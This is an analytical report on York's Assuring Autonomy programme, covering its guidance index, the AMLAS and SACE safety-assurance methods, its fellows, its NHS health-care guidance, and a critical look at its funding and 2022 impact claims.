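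| Controlling deviations | 4 | Sensing errors, ways to reduce the effects of faults |
| Gaining approval | 2 | Finding the rules that apply, understanding what they require |

The Centre describes these links as only "some of the guidance", so 27 is a minimum, though it may be close to the full number. Three of the headings have 15 entries between them. If each of the others has at least one, the index links to at least about 39 pieces, close to the highest count of the whole collection.

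The coverage is uneven. Human/machine interactions alone has eight entries, on subjects including social care, factories, hospitals, cars and aviation. The Body of Knowledge comes closest to McDermid's plan here, because a reader can compare how people in very different jobs work with machines. More than half of the headings with guidance are about building and testing the system, the subject York's researchers and most project teams knew best. There are entries on sensing, understanding and deciding, but none specifically on acting, perhaps because conventional engineering already deals fairly well with brakes and motors.

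The Body of Knowledge gives at least some guidance on several of the critical barriers, including simulation, explanations, training data and handover. But its index has no heading for risk acceptance or accident investigation. It is understandable that a team of engineers left out risk acceptance. The lack of guidance on investigations is more surprising, because the US accident investigation board had a member on the Programme's Governing Council.

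Both gaps matter most to the regulators, insurers and lawyers whom McDermid had hoped to reach. Regulators could still use the technical entries to learn what good evidence looks like, and lawyers could use them to question expert witnesses. But the index listed little to help anyone decide whether a risk was acceptable, or what data a company should keep in case of a crash.

### AMLAS and SACE

A further weakness, even for developers, is that an engineer can use a collection of separate entries to judge a set of training data, but not to check whether the whole safety case is complete. From 2021 York put more of its effort into complete methods, which take an engineer through the work in order.

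In February 2021, York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a six-stage method for machine-learning components such as pedestrian detectors. Engineers first define the component's role in the wider system, then turn the system's safety needs into requirements for the model. The other four stages cover collecting data, training the model, verifying it and putting it into use. These four match the stages in an earlier paper on the machine-learning lifecycle, which York researchers wrote with a fellow from a defence laboratory. At each stage, engineers produce specified evidence and use it to fill in a template for part of the safety argument. They can go back a stage if the evidence is poor, as York and Bosch would have had to do after finding no British crossings in their data. People downloaded AMLAS about 700 times in 2021. Downloading a long technical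 document probably shows more serious interest than viewing a page, though many people who download a method never apply it.

AMLAS starts from the system's safety requirements, which engineers must work out first. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, by Hawkins, Osborne and colleagues (2022), sets out how to do this. It is dated July 2022 and was published that August. SACE has eight stages and covers the whole machine in its surroundings. For a self-driving car, engineers would describe the roads and conditions in which it will drive, identify dangerous situations, such as a child running out from behind a bus, and decide how the car should operate safely in them. They would then set safety requirements, check that the design meets them, and deal with the ways in which parts could fail. Another stage covers what happens when the car leaves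 its permitted conditions, such as when fog comes down, which is the barrier York had called bounding behaviour. The last stage is verification. Richard Hawkins of York explained in Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance* that the AMLAS safety case for a learned component fits inside the SACE safety case for the whole system. The Foundation, which was the main funder and so not a neutral judge, called SACE the first method to define a detailed process for building a safety case for an autonomous system.

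SACE also requires engineers to look beyond the machine. Hawkins argued that assurance work has to cover the machine's surroundings and the interactions between everyone and everything in them. A hospital's AI tool, for example, becomes part of a course of treatment that may involve many staff. If a nurse reads its advice on a busy ward and has no time to question it, tests of the software alone won't reveal the danger. The TIGARS team had made a similar point about drivers, but an engineer had to find their entry and decide what to do about it, whereas SACE makes the subject part of a required sequence.

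### Whether the methods fulfilled the plan

AMLAS and SACE fulfilled the part of McDermid's plan that concerned developers, arguably better than a wiki could have. They are free, practical and general enough for several industries. An assessor can also use their stages to look for missing steps in a company's safety case, so they have some value to regulators.

They did not fulfil the rest. The Foundation described SACE as guidance for system developers, safety engineers and assessors, a much narrower readership than McDermid had in mind, and neither method settles what risk the public should accept. People from companies and other universities had written entries for the Body of Knowledge, whereas six people from the Programme at York wrote SACE. They published it under a licence that lets anyone share it, even commercially, but not distribute an altered version. This protects engineers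 from unofficial copies with a step missing, but it also makes SACE much less open to change than a wiki, because a hospital or carmaker can't publish an adapted edition without permission.

York may have had good reasons for the change. Experts in different industries can write separate entries without agreeing with one another, but a method has to be consistent throughout, which is easier for a small team to manage. The outside projects could still test the methods and show where they failed. Too few outsiders may also have offered to write for a website that gave them little academic credit, though York has not given this as a reason.

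By the end of the Programme, the team presented its work mainly through the methods. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and Habli, 2024) organises its overview of the subject around the topics of SACE and AMLAS rather than the four areas of the Body of Knowledge.

The Body of Knowledge is now in effect an archive. The latest version of its structure that York offers for download dates from July 2019. In June 2024 the entry by Bloomfield and colleagues was in the guidance section of York's website, but by August 2026 York had moved it to the pages about the former Programme. Anyone can still read it, but the research review they recommend as recent dates from 2019, and driving technology has changed a great deal since then. SACE, however, is still in active use at York, where Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) issued version 1.1 of *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous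 Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* under the Centre's name in July 2026.

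## The fellowships

Programme Fellows were among the first to write for the Body of Knowledge. They were visitors who worked with the York team for a short time while keeping their jobs elsewhere. The fellowships used little of the Programme's money, but one led to a paper whose four stages reappear in AMLAS, York's method for machine-learning components.

### How the scheme worked

People from industry, universities and regulatory organisations anywhere in the world could apply. While applications were open, the University of York's *Programme Fellows* offered to cover reasonable travel, accommodation and living costs for a one-month stay at the university. It did not mention a salary, so fellows' usual employers presumably kept paying them.

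The University of York's 2019 call for applicants, *Contribute to the safe introduction and adoption of RAS*, lists seven areas of work for fellows. Four are research problems: defining the critical barriers, finding ways to certify systems that use AI, setting principles for the design of learning systems, and reassessing risk while such a system is in use. The other three are writing for the Body of Knowledge, producing joint papers and funding proposals, and building a community of people interested in the subject.

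A month is too short to work out how to certify AI, so York probably saw the stay as the start of a longer collaboration. While the scheme was running, York described all 19 fellows as "current", though they almost certainly weren't all in York at once.

The scheme was cheap. A month's travel and living costs would rarely exceed £10,000, even for a visitor from Australia or Brazil. At £10,000 each, 19 fellows would have cost £190,000, or 1.6% of the Programme's £12 million and slightly less than the average demonstrator project cost. The actual cost was probably lower, because other funders paid for some of the work. The German Research Foundation paid for the York fellowship of Mario Gleirscher, who uses mathematical methods to check the software that controls robots.

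### The 19 fellows

The final version of the University of York's *Programme Fellows* names everyone who took part, almost always with an employer.

| Type of employer | Fellows | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 8 | Brasilia, Bremen, KU Leuven, Leeds, Liverpool, Macquarie (Sydney), Oxford, Tehran |
| Companies | 5 | BMW, Bosch, Argo AI (self-driving cars), CACI and Kyndryl (both information technology) |
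| Safety consultancies | 2 | Roger Rivett, working independently, and Mark Sujan of Human Reliability Associates, who also worked at Warwick Medical School |
| Government laboratories | 2 | The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of the UK Ministry of Defence |
| Applied research institutes | 1 | Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, Germany |
| Hospitals | 1 | Bradford Teaching Hospitals |
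| Regulators | 0 | |

York says the fellows came from industry, universities and regulatory bodies, but its list shows none of the 19 working for a regulator. The list gives only one job for each person, and at least one fellow had changed jobs since joining the scheme, so some could have worked for a regulator earlier. Even so, regulators had at most a small part in a scheme that York had designed partly for them.

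Their absence matters because several of the critical barriers are questions that regulators have to answer, such as whether to accept a risk that is hard to estimate. A small regulator with one or two AI specialists might not have been able to spare one for a month. Mark Nicholson, who teaches system safety at York, did give courses on autonomous systems to the Vehicle Certification Agency and the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, according to the university. But a course mainly teaches York's methods, and a fellowship would have given regulators a chance to change them.

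Shipping is also missing, which is odd because the programme's money came from a ship-inspection business. At least five fellows had worked on cars and three on health care, but none was employed by a shipping company or maritime body.

York's two versions of the list link research papers to eight fellows, and blog posts to one more. Surprisingly, only two of the eight academics have papers beside their names, compared with six of the 11 other fellows. The numbers are small, and York may not have kept the entries up to date, but the list does not suggest that people from outside universities were less able to contribute to research.

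Lydia Gauerhof of Bosch, for example, was first author on the pedestrian-detection paper that found no British crossings in its training data. She also wrote a post for the Programme on choosing data that reflect what a system is supposed to do. Tarek Nakkach, a lawyer at Kyndryl in the United Arab Emirates, wrote four posts on who is liable when an autonomous system hurts someone. They covered the country's civil code, the remedies open to an injured person, how other legal systems compare, and what the country should change. The Body of Knowledge had little for lawyers, so Nakkach's posts helped, although a lawyer in Britain or Japan could use only parts of them.

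### Rob Ashmore and the machine-learning lifecycle

Rob Ashmore, from the defence laboratory Dstl, said the Programme's mix of universities, charities, government and industry put it in a good position to be practical about an urgent problem without giving up sound theory. York chose this favourable comment for its call for more applicants.

Ashmore's best-documented contribution is *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019), a long survey he wrote with Radu Calinescu and Colin Paterson of the York team during his fellowship. It reviews the methods developers can use to produce evidence that a machine-learning model is safe enough for its job. The survey follows a model through four stages, from the collection of its training data to its use in a working machine, whereas earlier surveys had mostly covered one kind of model or one part of the process.

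The first stage is data management. Developers collect examples, label them, create extra ones where real examples are scarce, and set some aside for later tests. The authors wanted the resulting data to have four properties:

- **Relevant:** the examples match the setting where the machine will work. Pictures of German road signs are no use for a car that will drive in Britain.
- **Complete:** the examples cover the range of situations in suitable combinations. If every cow in the data stands in a green field, a model may learn to recognise the field.
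- **Balanced:** no important group is too rare. Data from volunteers, for instance, may come almost entirely from people aged 20 to 40.
- **Accurate:** the measurements and labels are right. This can be hard even for careful people, who may disagree about whether someone walking astride a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist.

The pedestrian videos that York and Bosch examined fell short on the first three properties, and nobody could confirm the fourth.

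Completeness is the hardest of the four to show. Suppose that a model accepts small black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and that each pixel can have any of 256 shades. The set of all possible inputs, which Ashmore and colleagues call *I*, then contains 256 to the power of 65,536 images. That number has more than 157,000 digits. Most of these images are meaningless speckle, so developers need to know which parts of *I* matter. The authors pick out three:

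- *O*, the inputs the model can expect in its normal surroundings
- *F*, the inputs it may receive when another part of the system fails
- *A*, the inputs an attacker may send it.

A fly on the camera lens belongs in *O*, because flies are part of the surroundings, but a crack in the lens belongs in *F*. The distinction affects how developers get their data. They can film flies, rain and low sun by driving for long enough, but they will probably have to create many of the images for *F* artificially, because driving with broken cameras is expensive and dangerous. For *A*, they can try every known kind of attack but can't collect examples of attacks that nobody has invented.

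In 2019 there was no settled way to measure how well a data set covered any of the three. Developers could at least search for large empty regions, which are combinations of features with no examples. If the machine later receives an input from the middle of such a region, it should be able to detect that its model has no relevant training and treat the answer with caution.

In the second stage, model learning, developers choose a type of model and train it. They want it to perform well, cope with small disturbances, be reusable, and work in a way that people can interpret. They may start from a model that someone else has trained for a similar task. This saves time and data, but the older model may contain faults, and the paper described ruling them out as an unsolved problem. If training goes badly, the developers return to the first stage for better data.

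In the third stage, verification, testers run the trained model on examples that were not used to train it. Ideally the testers are independent of the developers and have their own data. They may also use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that the model has some property, typically that it gives the same answer for every input within a certain distance of a given image.

The distance in such a proof measures how much the pixel values change, but engineers need to know about changes in the world. Fog alters almost every pixel, so a proof that covers tiny changes to an image may not cover fog. Other researchers had added realistic fog or lens distortion to road images and checked that the model's answer stayed the same. Ashmore and colleagues thought these tests were more relevant to driving, but nobody had a general way of designing them for other uses.

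Testers also have no clear point at which to stop. They can measure how much of a neural network their tests have activated, but in 2019 nobody had shown how much was enough, or even that activating more of the network made the model safer in practice.

In the last stage, deployment, engineers connect the model to the rest of the machine. They have to protect the machine from the model's occasional wrong answers, and monitor the inputs and surroundings in case conditions differ from what the developers assumed. They may later update the model with data from use, which takes them back to the first stage.

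The paper lists 29 unsolved problems in the first three stages. Eleven are about data, and almost none of those 11 concern the learning process. The paper also suggests that researchers had neglected the accuracy of data because so many used the same ready-made collections, which was a fair criticism of the field at the time.

AMLAS, which York published two years later, adds two stages before these four, because Ashmore and colleagues had assumed that someone had already worked out what the model must do. AMLAS is also a set of instructions, while the survey describes many methods with their strengths and limits and leaves the reader to choose.

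The survey was therefore very likely a foundation for AMLAS, though it is impossible to say how much of the survey depended on Ashmore. The three authors contributed equally, and York's researchers might have written something similar without him. Alec Banks, a senior principal scientist and Dstl's second fellow, also has research papers linked to his fellowship.

### Simon Burton, from Bosch to York

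Simon Burton's fellowship is better evidence of how the scheme affected relations between York and industry. He worked at Bosch, the car-parts maker, when he joined. He later said that someone in his position would normally pay a university to do research for him, and that the Programme had "turned the usual model on its head". By then he had moved to the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, which is why York's list names it as his employer.

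The reversal probably changed the choice of subject more than the funding. York covered a fellow's expenses, but the fellow's employer presumably still paid a month's salary, which for a senior engineer could easily be more. A company that commissions research normally chooses the subject and may keep the results to itself. Burton joined a group that was working on problems common to many industries and publishing most of its results. His employer also gained something, as he said in 2019 that the fellowship gave him access to new research he could use in his day job.

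Burton had earned his PhD at York while working in the university's safety engineering group, then spent decades managing research and development at companies including DaimlerChrysler. The fellowship renewed his connection with York. If the scheme depends on such connections, it may find it harder to attract people who have never heard of the university.

He has since returned permanently as professor of systems safety and the Centre's business lead, responsible for getting its research into industrial use. He also convenes the international working group behind ISO PAS 8800, the standard on AI in road vehicles. A month's fellowship deserves no credit for this, since he already had the experience that a standards body looks for. But the scheme, which cost only a few flights and some accommodation, kept York in touch with someone who would help write the car industry's rules on AI.

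Mark Sujan took a similar path. He came as a consultant on human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and with each other, and York also lists him on two demonstrator projects. He is now a professor on the Centre's academic team. York had said that fellows took new skills back to their own organisations, and many probably did, but for Burton and Sujan the scheme also seems to have led to jobs at York.

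### Tom Lawton and intensive care

Tom Lawton is a consultant in anaesthesia and intensive care in Bradford and heads his hospital trust's work on clinical AI. York lists three papers he co-wrote with its researchers.

One paper, by Yan Jia, Lawton and colleagues, is about using a neural network to predict when a patient is ready to come off a mechanical ventilator. A patient who comes off too early may be unable to breathe and need the tube put back, while each extra day on the machine increases the risk of infection and weakens the breathing muscles. A model that is right nine times out of ten could still be unacceptable if most of its errors are of the more dangerous kind.

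*Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2021), by Jia, Lawton and colleagues, deals with the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Engineers can easily measure how often a model's advice matches what doctors did, but they need a clinician to tell them which differences could kill a patient and which are ones on which good doctors might disagree. Without that knowledge, they can't write the safety requirements from which an AMLAS safety case begins.

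The third paper applied the method outside engineering. In 2020 Ibrahim Habli of York and colleagues including Lawton and Sujan proposed an assurance case for the models scientists were using to predict the spread of COVID-19. Governments were relying on these models to decide whether to close schools and businesses. An assurance case is like a safety case but can support other kinds of claim, such as that a forecast is reliable enough for a particular decision. The modellers would have had to set out their assumptions and evidence where others could challenge them.

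Lawton was not the first author of any of the three, so he seems to have supplied clinical knowledge to projects that York's researchers led. That was arguably the best use of a working doctor's time. It may also have had a lasting effect on York, where Jia has continued to work on AI that advises doctors and now leads a project on how such systems should explain their advice.

### The Centre's fellowships

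York listed the Programme's main achievements as numbers of projects, papers and people trained, and did not mention the fellows. It kept the idea of a fellowship, however. The University of York's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy Fellowships* offers four places a year to people who develop, use, approve or regulate autonomous systems in safety-critical fields. Applicants can live anywhere but must work for a non-academic organisation, a requirement that eight of the original 19 fellows would not have met.

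The new scheme is still small. Four fellowships at £10,000 each would cost £40,000 a year. Applicants discuss their plans with the Centre's staff, then submit an application of up to four pages with proposed dates and a budget for travel and living costs. The Centre's executive group judges each application on the applicant's background, what they would contribute, and the likely effect of the work.

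The work has changed more than the terms. Fellows in the first scheme could help with research problems or write for the Body of Knowledge. The Centre suggests work such as reviewing regulations, matching policy questions to existing research, writing briefing papers, talking to policy advisers, organising workshops and preparing training for the fellow's own employer. York says it needs help making sure its guidance reaches the right people and suits their needs.

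This may be a response to the gaps in the first scheme, which attracted many academics and apparently no regulators, though York doesn't say so. Another possible reason is that academics can work with York through joint research grants, so they have less need of a fellowship. The Centre also inherited finished methods from the Programme, and it now needs people to apply them more than people to help invent them.

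York's staff page has biographies of six fellows of the Centre.

| Fellow | Background | Subject of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Burr | Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI | Ethical and trustworthy design of AI |
| Margaret Horton | Medical technology companies Philips and Paige; now a consultant | Safety and adoption of AI in diagnosis |
| Dipali Kuchekar | Lloyd's Register | Assurance of autonomous ships |
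| Matt Osborne | Independent consultant | Software safety and decisions by autonomous systems |
| Roger Rivett | Jaguar Land Rover | Safety arguments for self-driving vehicles |
| Bernard Twomey | Merchant Navy, then Lloyd's Register | Regulation of autonomous shipping |

Rivett was also a fellow of the original Programme, and Osborne co-wrote SACE, York's method for whole systems, so at least two of the six already knew York's work well. Two full years of the scheme would produce eight fellows, so York may have left some places empty or removed people from the page when their fellowships ended.

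Some of these six fellows are closer to regulation than most of the original 19 were, though none of their biographies lists a government regulator as the fellow's current employer. Twomey has worked on rules for autonomous shipping since 2017 and advises a Danish maritime association at the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency that sets safety rules for ships. Kuchekar works with regulators and shipowners on standards for ships that operate with less and less human control.

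The two of them also add shipping, which the first scheme lacked. Kuchekar's fellowship again raises the Foundation's potential conflict of interest, because her employer could profit from selling assurance for autonomous ships. The risk seems modest, since rival inspection companies can also use York's free methods. It would become more serious if York's advice to regulators began to favour one company's way of working.

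The biographies describe what the six are working on but don't list any papers or guidance from their fellowships. Much of what the Centre asks for, such as a workshop or a conversation with a policy adviser, would leave little public record even if it went well.

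## Partnerships and the 2022 impact review

Each fellow could take York's methods back to only one employer, so the Programme also worked with larger organisations to reach whole industries. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assuring autonomy for the benefit of all* lists the NHS and the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, among them. The Programme also had defence partners in Australia and the UK. York's work with NHS Digital led to official health-care guidance. The Institute for Safe Autonomy gave the Programme a new building, and contacts with the research councils gave it some influence over public spending. In autumn 2022, two hired evaluators assessed what the Programme had achieved.

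### NHS Digital and the health-care guidance

NHS Digital ran national technology services for the health service in England, and its job included making sure staff could use technology safely to treat patients. Its link with York began through Shakir Laher, one of its safety engineers, who had worked with Ibrahim Habli as a master's student at York, according to the University of York's *Supporting technology adopters to assure the safety of the autonomous systems*. The Programme later funded a demonstrator project with NHS Digital, the British Standards Institution and the company Human Factors Everywhere. The team added AI and its assurance problems to NHS Digital's clinical safety training syllabus, then considered what manufacturers should do.

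Two NHS standards in England already required safety cases for software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use their products. But the University of York reports that the team found no published standard on the problems specific to assuring AI, and little research to help. AMLAS, York's six-stage method for assuring machine-learning components, could fill the gap if it suited medicine.

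Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022) put this question to two manufacturers in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*. One had developed software that helps radiologists decide whether to recall a patient after a mammogram. The other had developed software that predicted which patients were most likely to need emergency care, so that the company's staff could coach them to manage their health. Each company took part in three one-hour online workshops and answered written questions about every stage of AMLAS.

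Both companies accepted that a model's safety depends on the system around it. But neither explicitly derived the model's safety requirements from an analysis of that system, which is where AMLAS begins. They judged safety mostly by performance scores.

The emergency-care company, for instance, wanted its model to score above 0.80 on the area under the curve, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Given one random patient who will need emergency care and one who won't, a model that scores 0.80 will assign the first patient the higher risk about four times in five. However, the model could do much worse for people with a rare disease and its overall score would hardly change.

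The company also wanted no false negatives, or missed patients, for extreme events such as death. It can miss fewer patients by flagging more, but more of the warnings will then be false, and its coaches will have less time for the people who need them. The acceptable number of false warnings depends on what the coaches do with them, so engineers can't work it out from the model's scores.

Neither company set explicit safety requirements for its data. Both used real records from partner health-care organisations, and such records can leave out people who never attended. Both also had practical objections to AMLAS and wanted software to keep most of the logs it requires. The emergency-care company warned that engineers might see safety as extra work that distracts them from their main job.

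Laher and his co-authors thought AMLAS covered too little of what happens after deployment. The mammogram company planned to freeze its model before use but recalibrate it at any new site where it performed poorly. Hospitals could therefore end up with slightly different versions, and someone would have to check that the safety argument still held for each.

They concluded that AMLAS was suitable for health care if manufacturers also had guidance specific to the field. The University of York summarises the result as close alignment with actual practice. This overstates the match, because neither company was taking the step on which the rest of the method depends. The difference is arguably a better reason to use AMLAS than close alignment would be, since companies would learn little from a method they already followed.

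The review is weak evidence that AMLAS works. The Programme funded it, and it relied on six hours of workshops. Habli, who helped to write AMLAS, was a co-author, and Laher listed both York and NHS Digital as affiliations. Other co-authors worked for Kheiron Medical Technologies and Health Navigator, which appear to be the two manufacturers. One question was whether the company agreed that part of AMLAS was "a sensible approach", which makes it easy to say yes. The companies discussed the method but did not use it to build a complete safety case, so nobody learned whether one would help an assessor to spot a dangerous product. Laher and colleagues acknowledge that more manufacturers might have raised other issues.

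The review led to practical guidance from NHS Digital. *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, last edited in February 2023, has the same five themes as the review.

| Problem in the review | NHS Digital's advice to manufacturers |
|---|---|
| Companies did not derive the model's requirements from the whole system | First look for hazards across the patient's whole course of care, using suitable techniques such as the six listed |
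| AMLAS did not specify where clinicians should take part | Involve them at six points, including checking the data and testing the installed system |
| Companies treated good scores as a sign of safety | Justify the choice of each score, and set requirements for qualities such as how well staff can understand the output |
| It was unclear where AMLAS covered changes in patient data over time | Set a requirement for this early, and show at deployment that the model meets it |
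| AMLAS did not explicitly include the hospital in deployment | Agree with the hospital who will monitor the model and who will manage changes |

The guidance also warns manufacturers not to assume that past records from the hospital where they will install a model are free of bias, because differences in staff, equipment and procedures affect what gets recorded. In their review, Laher and his co-authors had wanted extra stages for the period after deployment, but NHS Digital fitted its advice on monitoring into the existing final stage. This keeps the method short but leaves less detail about the years when patients will depend on the model.

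The project also involved a regulator, which the fellowships apparently did not. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency worked with NHS Digital to write a Body of Knowledge entry on how to find the rules that apply to a product.

Laher said NHS Digital might have arrived at a similar process from existing research, but never had staff who could concentrate on it and finish as quickly. He also valued York's detailed guidance on how to do the work as well as what to do. As a former York student he was well disposed to the university, but his account is believable partly because he credits York with a fairly modest contribution.

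Publication by NHS Digital gave AMLAS an official standing that York could not have given it alone, but the guidance only advises manufacturers who use AMLAS and does not require anyone to adopt it. NHS Digital merged into NHS England soon afterwards, by April 2023, according to a note later added to NHS England's *Digital clinical safety strategy* (2021). NHS England is now reviewing both safety-case standards because digital technology has become central to care, as its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains. If the revised standards recommended AMLAS, far more manufacturers would have a reason to use it.

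### The Institute for Safe Autonomy

In July 2019 York announced a £35 million building for research on safe robots. Research England, a public body that funds universities, would pay £10.5 million, and industrial and philanthropic partners would pay the other £24.5 million, according to the University of York's *York to establish new £35m research facility for safety of robotics* (2019). Two years later the cost had risen to £45 million, according to the university's *New director for £45m robotics research centre at York* (2021). By then the plans included a laser laboratory for quantum research, a rooftop laboratory for high-altitude communications, a pool for underwater robots and space for about 100 people.

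York did not explain the increase in either announcement. Research England's grant stayed at £10.5 million, so if the cost rose, someone else paid the extra £10 million. Construction was due to start in April 2020, just after Britain entered its first pandemic lockdown, which could easily have raised the cost. York may have paid at least some of the increase, since its 2021 announcement lists university funds among the sources and the earlier one does not.

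York may instead have left the Foundation's £10 million grant for the Programme out of the first total and included it in the second. York said in 2019 that the grant would be "part of the Initiative", and the two totals differ by exactly that amount. But the match could be a coincidence, and the grant could equally have been part of the £24.5 million from the start.

The Programme can't have put £10 million into construction, because York had already committed about a third of the grant to demonstrators. In its *ISA Market Assessment*, a survey of possible customers for training, the university thanks the Foundation for supporting the Institute but does not say whether that support was the Programme's grant or a separate gift.

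As a founding partner, the Programme mainly contributed people and expertise. Assurance was one of the Institute's three research areas, alongside design and communications, and the Programme's team was already working on it. That team, and a charity committed to paying for it, probably strengthened York's case for public money, as did York's other research groups, including one led by Ana Cavalcanti and a centre for quantum technologies. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy now has its address in the building.

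### The research councils

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder of university research, led a £33 million programme called Trustworthy Autonomous Systems, launched in 2020. Part of the money went to research groups called nodes, each with its own topic. Members of the Assuring Autonomy Programme had talked to the council while it was preparing its business case. In the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *How has the research landscape for safe autonomous systems changed?*, Helen Niblock, who manages the council's relations with organisations in the north-east of England, Yorkshire and the Humber, said that York "influenced the topics of the nodes".

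The council then held an open competition, and York won the node on resilience. The node's leader was Radu Calinescu, who had written the survey of the machine-learning lifecycle with Ashmore and Paterson.

The funder's account is useful because universities often claim to have influenced policy, but officials seldom confirm it. However, Niblock did not say which topics York had suggested or what the council would have chosen without its advice. York was also advising on a competition it would later enter. This was not improper, because research councils have to consult specialists, and most specialists work at universities that will apply. Still, people tend to recommend the subjects they know best, and York had longer than most to think about the topics. The open competition reduced York's advantage but did not remove it.

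York probably influenced what the council funded more than how much it spent. The council's spending on AI technologies grew from £56 million in 2016 to £128 million in 2022, and its spending on AI training grew from £31 million to £102 million. Interest in AI was growing almost everywhere in those years, and a £12 million safety programme can't have caused much of the increase.

Niblock also said there had been no framework for this work and, if York had not done it, "I don't know who would have done it." She did not claim that nobody would have. Her praise comes from an official whose job includes good relations with York, in an interview that York published.

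### The 2022 impact review

The two evaluators worked from September to November 2022, and the Programme published a summary that December, which is now on the website as the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *AAIP Impact Report 2022* (2022). Its main figures were:

- £41.6 million leveraged by the Programme, meaning money from other sources that its own grant had helped to attract
- £14 million leveraged by the demonstrator projects
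- more than 1,200 downloads of guidance
- a reach of 29 countries.

On these figures, every pound of the £12 million attracted about £3.50 more. The demonstrators, at £5.5 million, attracted about £2.50 for each pound.

Lloyd's Register Foundation's *We are Assuring Autonomy* describes the evaluators as independent and says they drew on 13 in-depth case studies, interviews with team members, survey data from the Programme's community, and workshops they attended. Nearly all of this evidence would have come from people who worked for the Programme or chose to stay in touch with it. They knew its work best, but most had reasons to think well of it.

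The people most likely to be critical were outside the community. An engineer who had downloaded AMLAS and found it too laborious would probably not have joined the community or answered its survey, and the same may be true of a regulator who preferred another method or a team whose application York had rejected. The evaluators may have found some unconvinced people anyway, but the Foundation's account mentions none.

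There also seems to be no public explanation of who chose the 13 cases, or how. If York suggested its best ones, they could show what the Programme achieved when things went well, but not how often that happened. York does not appear to have published the evaluators' full report, which would help to clarify the selection, how many people answered the survey and what they were asked.

York had published SACE, its method for whole systems, only a month before the evaluation began, so the evaluators could have found few companies that had used it. The published summary was partly an argument for continuing the Programme, whose original five-year contract was about to end. It includes profiles of the lead researchers and a vision for the next five years, though it also covers the lessons the team had learned.

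An evaluation of the Advanced Propulsion Centre, published by the UK government, used a tougher test. The centre funds cleaner vehicle technology, and the evaluators estimated that 67% of the research spending would not have happened without its grants. Their evidence included companies that had applied and been turned down. Several had continued with their projects, but usually on a smaller scale, with less money and more slowly.

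York could have tried something similar with the teams it rejected in its demonstrator calls. If most of them had found money elsewhere and involved regulators anyway, the Programme would have made less difference than it seemed to. Evidence that most had dropped the safety work would have supported the charity's grant much more strongly than any total of leveraged funding could. The sample would have been small, but even ten interviews would have helped.

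### What the leveraged money might include

"Leveraged" funding can range from a company's agreement to pay for half of a project only if the Programme pays for the other half, to a grant that a researcher who once worked on the Programme would have won anyway. York has apparently not published a breakdown of the £41.6 million, so it is hard to tell how much of it is of each kind.

The Institute's building matters most here because it cost so much. The total is too small to include the full £45 million, but it could include the £35 million that York first announced, or only the public grant of £10.5 million.

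| Building money included in the £41.6 million | Amount left for everything else | Left for each pound of the Foundation's £10 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | £41.6 million | £4.16 |
| Research England's grant | £31.1 million | £3.11 |
| The whole cost announced in 2019 | £6.6 million | £0.66 |

These are only illustrations, but they range from an impressive result for a research programme to a fairly ordinary one. Counting the whole £33 million of the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme would have a similar effect, and would be misleading because York influenced that programme but won only part of it. It would be reasonable to count York's share. The total is too small to include both the £33 million and the £35 million.

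Two funders can also each claim to have attracted the other's money. Research England says its building fund has allocated £900 million and attracted over £2 billion from businesses, charities and donors. If the Foundation's grant was part of York's match funding, Research England could count that grant as money its fund had attracted, while the Programme could count Research England's grant as money the Foundation had attracted. Both claims might be fair, because each funder may have made the other more willing to pay, but adding them together would exaggerate what either funder had caused.

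It is also unclear whether the demonstrators' £14 million is part of the £41.6 million. If it is, the rest of the Programme leveraged £27.6 million, and if it is separate, the total is £55.6 million. The £14 million could include the partners' own contributions, such as staff time, which some funders count at full cost even when the employer would have paid those salaries anyway.

### Downloads and the final totals

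If the 1,200 downloads are for AMLAS alone, people downloaded it about 700 times in 2021 and roughly 500 times in the first nine to eleven months of 2022, so interest was holding up almost two years after publication.

The total does not show how many of them used it, and Niblock said the influence of guidance depends on how widely people adopt it. The NHS project is better evidence, although it involved only two manufacturers, because it recorded what engineers thought of each stage. A count of finished AMLAS safety cases that regulators had accepted would be better still. The figure of 29 countries is also weak evidence, since a single reader can add a country to the list.

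The evaluation counted 178 papers from the Programme by late 2022, but the University of York gives 169 for all six years. The difference is small, but a total should not fall when a programme runs for another year, which suggests that the two counts followed different rules. The final figure covers only peer-reviewed papers, so the earlier one may have included reports or papers still under review.

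The university's final list also includes more than 1,000 people trained, contributions to 14 research, regulatory and standards publications, and public events that reached over 1,000 people in person. It gives no figure for leveraged money to compare with the earlier £41.6 million.

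## From programme to Centre for Assuring Autonomy

By June 2023 the Foundation had agreed to keep funding the work at York after the Programme's planned end that December. It also gave new money to the Alan Turing Institute, whose research on data in engineering it had supported over the same period. The Foundation's *Report and financial statements 30 June 2023* (2023) gives the same aims for both: getting existing methods into industry faster, developing skills and building expertise in other countries. So York's programme became a centre partly because its funder was moving its large technology grants from research towards practical use.

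York's impact review had come out six months earlier and probably helped York's case, since the Foundation repeated several of the review's figures in the same accounts. Continuing also made practical sense because York had published SACE, its method for whole systems, only in August 2022. If the team had broken up sixteen months later, nobody would have been responsible for correcting the method or helping companies use it.

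According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Report and financial statements 30 June 2024* (2024), the first grant was for building new knowledge and turning it into frameworks, while the second is for working with the organisations that matter most to apply those frameworks to real machines, and for skills and education.

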